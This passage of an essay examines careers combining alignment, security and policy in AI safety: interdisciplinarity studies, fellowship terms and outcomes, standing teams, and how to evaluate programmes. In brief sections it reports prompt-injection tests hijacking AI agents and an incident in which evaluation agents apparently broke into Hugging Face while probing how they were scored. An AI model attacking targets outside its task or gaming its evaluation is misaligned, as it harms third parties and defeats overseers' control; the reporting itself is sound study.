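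The study also covers only people who had a publication record and a place at a research centre, so it provides little evidence about those who gave up early. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013 in *Slow convergence*. They measured how interdisciplinary each person was by the share of references in their dissertation-stage papers that went outside the paper's main discipline, and treated a career as over after five years without a publication. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by about year 8, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop.

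Berkes and colleagues note that year 8 is close to when a former postdoc might come up for tenure. That timing fits the idea that promotion committees push interdisciplinary researchers out, but low output as a student could also explain the early exits. Somebody with one or two papers at the dissertation stage can easily get an extreme score in either direction, and people who publish very little as students are more likely to stop publishing. This would account for why the most disciplinary quarter of researchers also stopped early. The survival curves are raw shares of each group, so they don't separate this effect from the career penalty for crossing fields.

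Researchers who stop publishing haven't necessarily failed. A biologist who joins a drug company may do excellent work and never publish again. The difference between stopping and failing is even larger in AI safety, since a researcher who moves to a laboratory's internal security team or a government institute would count as an exit. The study is more relevant to someone who wants a university career than to someone who would be happy at a laboratory.

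Among those who stayed, researchers who began with mixed work became more disciplinary, especially in the first few years after graduation, while those who began inside one discipline broadened out. Newcomers were consistently less interdisciplinary than established researchers. This pattern is consistent with researchers thinking that mixed work is risky before tenure and worthwhile afterwards, although they may also just have found new interests. In AI safety, a student who spends ten years building a reputation in one field before working on data-centre inspections might start after governments have settled the rules.

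The two studies seem to disagree about failures. Leahey and colleagues say that interdisciplinary scientists produce both more hits and more flops, because citations varied more among mixed papers. But a few big hits can increase variation without any extra flops. Berkes and colleagues counted flops directly, as papers with 11 citations or fewer, and found that mixed papers were less likely to be among them. Most of the difference was between papers that cited only their own discipline and papers that cited others even slightly.

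Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They measured this distance by comparing the sources cited in new and earlier work, across millions of papers and patents. The penalty has grown over five decades. It also appeared among researchers who moved into work on COVID-19, the closest parallel to AI safety because a sudden public need drew people in from elsewhere. A lawyer who tries to build the classifier herself has moved much further than a security researcher who starts attacking power sensors, and she would probably do better to find a co-author.

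In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that researchers who kept to a small, stable set of topics earned more citations, particularly early in their careers. This is compatible with the extra citations that Leahey and colleagues found for mixed work, because a person can cite widely while staying on one topic. Someone with the kind of specialism Campbell wanted, narrow but spanning two fields, could do both. If employers interpret the citations correctly, that looks like a better career than alternating between security and policy papers each year.

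### What AI safety employers ask for

MATS, a research training programme, interviewed 31 leading figures in AI safety about hiring in early 2024. Its report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, sorted the people employers wanted into three types. Connectors turn theory into testable research, iterators run experiments quickly and learn from them, and amplifiers manage and communicate. Employers most wanted iterators. Connectors come closest to cross-disciplinary researchers, but they link theory and experiment within technical research. A researcher who took the report as career advice would have worked on running experiments faster and had no particular reason to learn law or hardware security.

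The interviews were about technical teams, so they were unlikely to show much demand for lawyers. *Techies Wanted*, a later post urging people with technical backgrounds to consider AI policy, covers a wider range of employers, including think tanks, government agencies, AI companies and universities. It says technical people are in high demand in several parts of AI governance and describes who would suit each kind of work.

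| Kind of work | Main skills | Does it need a second field? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI models | Programming, machine learning, experimental design | Sometimes, such as biosecurity or cybersecurity |
| Monitoring and controlling AI chips | Chip design, secure hardware, cryptography, distributed systems | Policy knowledge helps in some roles |
| Protecting models from theft | Security, often with software engineering | Not usually |
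| Technical tools that make a policy less costly to adopt | Varies with the tool | Yes, an understanding of what the policy is for |

Model evaluation is the clearest example of employers wanting two skills in one person. Someone who tests whether a model can help a hacker has to know how models behave and what a hacker would need. Two people working side by side can also do this, which is probably easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a university.

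For work on chips, *Techies Wanted* says many crucial contributions need only technical skills, and that policy knowledge matters mostly for designing whole governance frameworks or dealing with policymakers. Likewise, in the data-centre inspection, policy knowledge matters mostly for the overall design rather than the components. The post's list of skills for this work omits machine learning, which the classifier depends on.

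Its entry on tools that make policies less costly makes the best case for mixed skills. One such tool might let outside auditors examine a model without being able to copy it. The post warns that people who don't understand the policy's purpose could drift into related technical work that doesn't help. A cryptographer might spend a year making a protocol ten times faster when regulators had rejected it because they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

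All of this comes from one advocate's description of suitable people, in a post written to persuade readers to apply. It is better evidence of what the work involves than of whom employers hire.

### Demand from audit laws

A law can create jobs that no employer would otherwise offer. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor deciding whether a company followed its own safety rules must understand the rules, the models and the company's security.

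The European Union's data protection law shows how a legal requirement can create a cross-disciplinary profession. It obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. Organisations then needed people who could read both a regulation and a description of a database, and a profession grew up to supply them. Because the law specified both the post and the knowledge it required, employers couldn't fill it with someone who knew only databases.

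After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, financial auditors of large American companies had to report on the companies' internal controls, many of which were in software. Accounting firms could send accountants and computer specialists on the same job, with a partner to combine their findings. This arrangement creates work for people from two fields, but only the partner needs to understand both.

The expertise an AI audit needs depends on what the auditor has to certify. If the auditor only has to confirm that a company has a written safety policy and keeps records of following it, a compliance lawyer can do most of the work. If the auditor has to judge whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, the audit needs security researchers, people who understand models, and someone who can turn their findings into a legal conclusion.

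The direct demand for auditors would also be small at first. If eight developers each needed a team of six for three months a year, that would come to 12 full-time jobs. The total might be several times that, because companies would need staff to prepare for the audits and governments would need staff to read the reports. It would still be small compared with the number of people who study machine learning or law each year. For a doctoral student, it might matter more that a professional route exists at all, since she could then learn a second field without relying entirely on getting tenure.

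Some skills for auditing a company for a state, such as checking records against what the machines did, also apply to inspecting a data centre for a treaty. But a company's auditor can usually ask for the access she needs, whereas the treaty inspectors' hardest questions arise because the operator may be a government that wants to cheat.

### Does scarcity protect people with two skills?

If few people understand both chips and treaties, those who do should be able to choose their jobs. Some heads of organisations that build evaluation tools say their field has too few applicants who combine technical skill with a sense of how governance works. A single technically informed adviser could matter a great deal to an influential policymaker. *Techies Wanted* describes a policymaker who hadn't known that adapting a finished model takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to train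 it. Learning this reportedly moved the policymaker towards restricting the open release of some models.

Being useful doesn't guarantee a researcher a job, because an employer must have the budget for a post and recognise a suitable candidate. In biomedicine, where funders have praised interdisciplinary work for decades, Berkes and colleagues cite evidence that interdisciplinary graduates had lower starting salaries, took more postdocs and had less stable employment than graduates who stayed in one discipline. They call this a puzzle, because high demand ought to produce good jobs. One possible explanation is that universities want more interdisciplinary research in general, while each department still hires for its own teaching and ranking.

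AI safety differs in ways that should help. Laboratories and think tanks don't need anyone to teach introductory networking, and they can create a post for a particular person within weeks. But the market for any exact combination of skills is thin. Suppose suitable posts for someone who knows chips and arms control appear at random, three times a year on average. The chance that none appears in the six months after her contract ends is

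$$e^{-1.5} \approx 22\%$$

even if she would win any post that did appear. A machine learning engineer faces far more competition for each job but almost never a six-month wait for a vacancy. The person with two skills can apply for the engineer's jobs as well, where she competes with people who spent all their time on engineering.

The scarcity argument is therefore strongest for someone who could already be hired for her skill in one field alone. A second skill takes time to learn, but it gives her more options without removing any. The argument is much weaker for someone who knows a moderate amount about several fields and would need an employer who wanted exactly that mixture.

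Employers could supply better evidence than either side has offered. If people with skills in two fields are scarce and in demand, jobs that need them should stay open longer than comparable single-field jobs, attract fewer qualified applicants and pay more. Laboratories and government institutes have these records for their own vacancies. The claim that such people have good job prospects currently rests on what recruiters and advocates say, and recruiters have a good reason to encourage applications even if they cannot hire everyone who applies.

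## Fellowships and joint teams that combine alignment, security and policy

A security researcher who wants to learn arms control needs a way to fund the time. Several AI safety organisations now run fellowships that pay for a few months of such learning. Others instead employ security researchers, machine learning researchers and policy specialists on the same teams.

### How each design changes expected credit

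The designs affect different terms of the earlier formula for credit per month, $c = aws/m$, where $a$ is the chance of acceptance, $w$ is the weight that employers give the paper, $s$ is the author's share and $m$ is the number of months. In the invented example, the single-field paper had an advantage of 25 to 1.

A fellowship that moves a person into another field affects $m$. If the researcher writing the mixed paper first needs six months to learn the second field, the project takes 18 months instead of 12, and the ratio rises to 37.5 to 1. A fellowship that pays for those six months brings it back to 25 to 1. The fellowship doesn't change reviewing or author order, although a fellow who goes on to a think tank will have an employer that uses different weights.

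A fellowship with mentors from several fields mainly affects $a$. Before a paper goes to reviewers, a security mentor can catch an unrealistic threat model and a legal mentor can catch a misread treaty. If this raised the chance of acceptance from 10% to 25%, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1.

A standing team with several kinds of specialist can change more, because the employer decides what counts. Suppose the employer gives every contributor full credit, values mixed and single-field work equally, and doesn't care whether a conference accepts either. Then the two projects differ only in the extra months the mixed one takes, and the ratio is 2 to 1. A member who later applied to a university would face the old ratio again.

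### Six fellowships

The table gives recent terms for six programmes, mostly from the programmes' own pages. The stipends at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, come from Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026). The Horizon Fellowship places people in American policy jobs. Its pay comes from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, its cohort size from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) and its length from a notice at Rutgers. RAND's terms come from a listing, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, except for its pay range. That comes from a newsletter, That Black Chemist, which makes it the least reliable figure in the table.

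| Programme | Size and length | Pay | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 in summer 2026; 12 weeks in winter 2027 | \$19,200, plus housing and meals | Seven tracks, including empirical alignment, systems security, and policy and governance |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 since early 2025; four months | \$3,850 a week | AI safety, AI security, machine learning engineering, reinforcement learning, economics and policy |
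| GovAI | 74 in 2025; three months | £12,000 in London | AI governance and policy |
| IAPS | Three months | \$15,000, or \$22,000 for senior fellows | AI policy |
| Horizon | 27 in 2025; one to two years | \$113,000 a year, or \$75,000 for junior fellows | US policy on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies |
| RAND | Usually six months, renewable up to three years | \$40,000 to \$200,000 a year | Technology and security policy |

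Horizon is the clearest case of a fellowship that moves people into policy. Its next fellows will train part-time from January to March 2027, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend April and May finding a host, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They start work by the summer in a government agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Past fellows include engineers, data scientists, lawyers and doctors. Applicants do not need policy experience, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing of the programme. A security engineer in a Senate office could explain to the people drafting a bill why an operator might forge a sensor's readings. But she would have no laboratory in which to build a better sensor, so her move would give the policy side someone who understands the technical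 problem while leaving one fewer researcher on the technical side.

GovAI and IAPS also bring people into policy, but to do research. GovAI lists computer science and cybersecurity among the backgrounds it wants, and its London research fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before they choose a project (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*). They can produce a journal article, report, op-ed or blog post. IAPS fellows write policy memos and reports and receive weekly coaching on their careers and projects, according to Opportunities for Africans. Some already have long careers. Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, had co-authored a Pentagon framework for governing AI-enabled weapons and represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations. The data-centre team would be lucky to find a treaty specialist with that background,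 and a three-month fellowship is long enough for her to learn what a workload classifier can and can't do.

Anthropic's fellows programme moves people towards machine learning. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows and now has a separate security stream, whose possible mentors include Nicholas Carlini, known for breaking machine learning defences. For that stream, Anthropic looks for experience with machine learning experiments and with offensive security work, such as finding software vulnerabilities. In one project that needed both fields, fellows built AI agents that found flaws worth \$4.6 million in blockchain contracts and two previously unreported vulnerabilities. Policy is harder to combine with machine learning and security. By September 2026 the programme had added a track in economics and policy, but USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) still lists strong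 Python programming as the main technical requirement, which would exclude most treaty lawyers.

### Mentors from more than one field

MATS covers the widest range of fields, but even there they are hard to combine. Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, each divided into streams with one or more mentors who share a research agenda. Someone can apply to both systems security and policy, but will end up in a stream that belongs to one of them.

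Some streams come close to mixed mentoring. The Anthropic stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme covers both alignment and security, and its mentors often supervise projects together. Each project has one primary mentor, who makes the main decisions, and may have others who attend meetings and comment. A fellow there could get advice from both an alignment researcher and a security researcher, though both would work for the same company. In one of the biosecurity streams, the mentor offers strategic direction based on knowledge of pandemics and American research policy, but says they won't debug code. A fellow who needs help with machine learning has to find it elsewhere.

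GovAI gives each research fellow one supervisor. Mentors from two different fields would improve $a$ the most, but none of the six programmes promises them, so a fellow gets them only by luck or by arranging it themselves.

MATS has nonetheless supported work on data-centre inspections. Kimpson's monitor of a chip's power supply and Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-fingerprinting device both came from authors who listed a MATS affiliation. Both are components, as one would expect from a 12-week project with one main mentor. A combined test would fit better into the extension phase, which lasts six to twelve months and pays \$7,680 a month. MATS accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension.

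Selection can also work against people from other fields. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions describes how the programme scored applicants to its empirical track in summer 2026:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

Here $R$ is research skill, $T$ technical execution and $S$ soft skills. MATS first multiplied $R$ by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. For an excellent researcher from a distant field, an $R$ of 80 therefore became 48, which lowered the final score by 16 points. Mentors with only a few months have good reason to prefer people who can start at once. But the rule favours applicants who already work in the field they want to join, which defeats the purpose of a fellowship for people changing fields.

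### What the alumni figures measure

The programmes report strong results. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% joined the company full-time. The opening of GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as destinations but gives no placement rate. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing gives a placement rate of 100%.

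To know whether a programme changed anyone's path, one has to know where its fellows would have gone without it. If $Y$ is the share of alumni who work in AI safety and $Y_0$ the share who would have done so anyway, the programme's effect is

$$\text{effect} = Y - Y_0$$

MATS has measured $Y$ at 75%. If $Y_0$, the share of its fellows who would have entered the field without it, is 20%, the effect is 55 percentage points, but if $Y_0$ is 70%, the effect is 5 points. Nobody can observe $Y_0$ directly, because all the fellows took part. The usual solution is to estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who didn't.

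$Y_0$ is probably high, because these programmes pick people who are already interested in AI safety and good at research. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS for around 120 places. Many of those it chose would have had other options. In an alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend.

Horizon's placement rate also doesn't show who stays in policy once the money ends. Horizon pays its fellows for one or two years, so a host office gets a skilled employee at little cost. Placing everyone shows that Horizon is good at matching fellows with offices. Anthropic's 35% partly reflects recruitment, since the company looks for fellows who want a full-time job there and then watches them work for four months.

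In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, Horizon and the Anthropic Fellows. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Her audit didn't cover GovAI, IAPS or RAND's fellowship.

Programmes have instead asked fellows what difference the programme made. In one MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made the difference. Earlier evaluations relied on even less evidence. For example, MATS's review of its spring 2024 extension used surveys of 16 and 18 people.

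The 2025 alumni survey's results depend heavily on who replied. Of the 106 respondents whom the unsigned analysis sorts by cohort, about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation, compared with 75% of all pre-2026 alumni in MATS's own count. The two figures may use different definitions, and the analysis gives a lower range in its summary, but people with a job in the field are also more likely to answer a survey about it.

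When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV or a reference can get one candidate a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good one. Thomas-Walters therefore adds the condition that a placement increases the number of capable people in the field only if the employer couldn't have filled the post just as well without it. Hardly anyone has asked employers whether they could have.

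Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied to her that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and that some alumni would not have been hired without it. He also pointed to organisations that alumni founded. The head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. This defence is fair, because one new organisation could matter more than dozens of placements, and its founder probably knows whether it depended on MATS. But researchers can also test whether MATS gets people into the field sooner by comparing how long fellows and similar applicants take to find their first job.

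A more basic difficulty for cross-disciplinary problems is that none of these figures measures whether alumni work across fields. A computer scientist who joins an interpretability team and a lawyer who joins a policy institute both count as successes, even if they never speak to each other.

### Three standing teams

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, employs people who study alignment, cyberattacks, the misuse of biology and AI's effects on society, so a project can draw on several fields without anyone changing employer. The institute also works with other organizations. Its staff wrote *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) with researchers from GovAI.

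A safety case is a structured argument that a system, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans and colleagues drafted one for the claim that an AI model isn't capable enough to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. It starts with the ways an attacker might use the model, then covers test tasks that stand in for those attacks, the conditions of the tests, and the results. Choosing tasks that resemble real attacks takes security expertise. Machine learning researchers have to make sure that a low score reflects the model's inability to do the task rather than poor prompting. The safety case must also satisfy a regulator. The preprint has seven authors, who would each get a share of 0.14 under the formula's equal split, but people on a government or think-tank salary don't need that share to keep their jobs.

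The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In September 2025, CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI staff measured performance and cost, then tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material the agents read. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the American models. The staff also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, which requires knowledge of politics as well as benchmarks.

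NIST published the evaluation on its own website, under the centre's name. That suits a government agency, but it gives a staff member little to show a university hiring committee. The government also chose the subject, having asked for evaluations of Chinese models in its AI Action Plan. Members of a standing team don't have to satisfy reviewers, but they do depend on the preferences of their funder. Ministers who wanted a training treaty could immediately assign a team to data-centre inspections, while ministers who opposed one could prevent anyone in government from working on the subject.

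RAND has more freedom to choose, since it works for many clients and also receives philanthropic money. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) examined how a company could stop thieves from copying the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The researchers described 38 ways to attack, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before. Sorting attackers by capability required knowledge of intelligence agencies as well as computers, and an AI company had to be able to use the defences without stopping its research.

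RAND published the work as one of its own research reports, with six named authors. A security conference would probably have wanted a new attack or a tested defence. The report has still been quite influential, and RAND can reward its staff for that influence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, uses RAND's levels to describe how well the company should protect its models.

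These three publications appeared as a preprint, a government evaluation and a think-tank report. Each shows that a standing team can finish cross-disciplinary work without first finding a conference for it. But they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often such teams produce joint work or how much staff time goes to single-field projects.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An emergency can bring security and alignment researchers together faster than career rewards can. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports the same day. METR measures what AI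 systems can do without human help, and Redwood studies how to control AI systems that might work against their operators.

After a break-in, security investigators usually work out how the intruder got in, what it reached and how to shut it out. This incident also required someone to explain why a group of AI agents had attacked a target outside their test. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. This alignment finding only makes sense alongside the security evidence of what the agents did.

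The organisations stayed separate, and each published under its own name. OpenAI had run the agents and held the records, and the nonprofits brought independence and experience in studying how models behave. The arrangement was closer to three specialists with a common deadline than to a single mixed team. It suited the problem because everyone was examining the same event, and the groups could correct one another's accounts of what happened.

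The reports came out just under six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, less than a third of the wait for a decision at the 2026 NeurIPS position paper track. The people involved in the investigation didn't need a conference to accept it before they published, and OpenAI had strong reasons to explain itself quickly because customers and regulators were watching.

Work on data-centre inspections lacks that kind of pressure. If a government secretly broke a training agreement, researchers from every relevant field would probably set aside other work to find out how, but the inspection system would have been more useful before the breach. Investigators also tend to study the failure that occurred more than the ones that might come next.

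### The cost of coordination

Joint work takes extra months no matter who funds it. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler measured part of this burden in *Coordination Costs and Project Outcomes in Multi-University Collaborations* (2007), using 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, tools and trained students. They also did less to coordinate, for example through meetings and a clear division of tasks.

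Cummings and Kiesler then tested whether coordination explained why projects involving more universities had poorer results. They used a mediation analysis, which checks how much of a link between two things disappears after accounting for a factor in between. Coordination largely explained the link, since multi-university projects did less of it even though they needed more.

An earlier study by the same pair, *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), helps separate the effects of working across institutions from those of working across disciplines. It examined 62 projects in another National Science Foundation programme. Projects involving more universities again did worse, but those involving more disciplines reported about as many good outcomes as those involving fewer. Meeting in person reduced some of the harm from being spread across universities.

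This supports standing teams, because it suggests that the data-centre project would suffer more from having its engineer, lawyer and security researcher at three universities than from their different training. If one institute employed all three, they could settle over lunch whether a change in the sensor affects the inspection rule. Leahey and colleagues found that combining distant fields slows research, which is a reason for doubt, but the scientists they studied lost less output when they kept working with the same people, and a permanent team makes that easier.

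This evidence is limited because investigators reported many of the outcomes themselves and the Foundation didn't assign universities to projects at random. For example, a team might recruit partners from five universities because its problem was unusually hard. The disciplines that a science agency funds together are also mostly closer to each other than chip measurement is to treaty law.

Coordination also costs money that project grants often don't cover. In a fellowship, the fellow does much of the coordinating and has three or four months to find the specialist the project lacks, learn enough to ask useful questions and persuade that person to help.

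### What a fair test would measure

Thomas-Walters proposes estimating a fellowship's effect from records that programmes already have, by comparing applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. If scores are a rough guide to ability, applicants a point apart are about equally promising, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs a clear cutoff.

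MATS doesn't have a simple admission cutoff, because mentors make the final choices. In summer 2026, roughly the top 600 applicants to its empirical track advanced to mentor review, and all tracks together made about 120 offers. Crossing the score cutoff therefore gave an applicant only a modest chance of a place, so comparing applicants just above and below it would dilute any effect of the program. Kidd also objects that MATS can't hand out places by lottery, because mentors are volunteers who want the strongest fellows they can get.

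MATS could avoid both problems by using the mentors' rankings to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person the same mentor put on the waiting list. No mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow. Some people on the waiting list would go to GovAI or Anthropic instead, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is useful for funders to know.

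The outcome has to fit the question. For cross-disciplinary work, a follow-up after three years could record whether a person had:

- finished a project that used methods from two of the three fields
- worked on it with someone trained in another field
- kept doing such work after the fellowship's money ended

If 10% of the people on the waiting list met this standard, MATS would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% among fellows. MATS has around 100 mentors per cohort, some of whom share a stream, so three or four cohorts might be enough. GovAI's DC programme has about 20 fellows per cohort and would have to pool its records with other programmes.

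One commenter suggested to Thomas-Walters that a single fellow in a cohort of 60 might account for about half of a programme's impact, and that comparing applicants near the cutoff would miss that person. She replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data on this, but her argument is somewhat weaker for cross-disciplinary work, because a brilliant machine learning researcher may well get into alignment without help and still never meet a treaty lawyer.

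Standing teams need a different test because an institute has no waiting list to serve as a comparison group. A funder could give the same problem to a joint team and to specialists working separately, each using a written specification, then pay outside security researchers to attack both designs. One contest would prove little. In ten contests, the joint teams would have to win about nine before luck became an unlikely explanation. If each side cost \$600,000, the invented price for a year of the data-centre team, ten contests would cost \$12 million. Thomas-Walters estimates that \$70 million or more has already gone into AI safety talent programmes.
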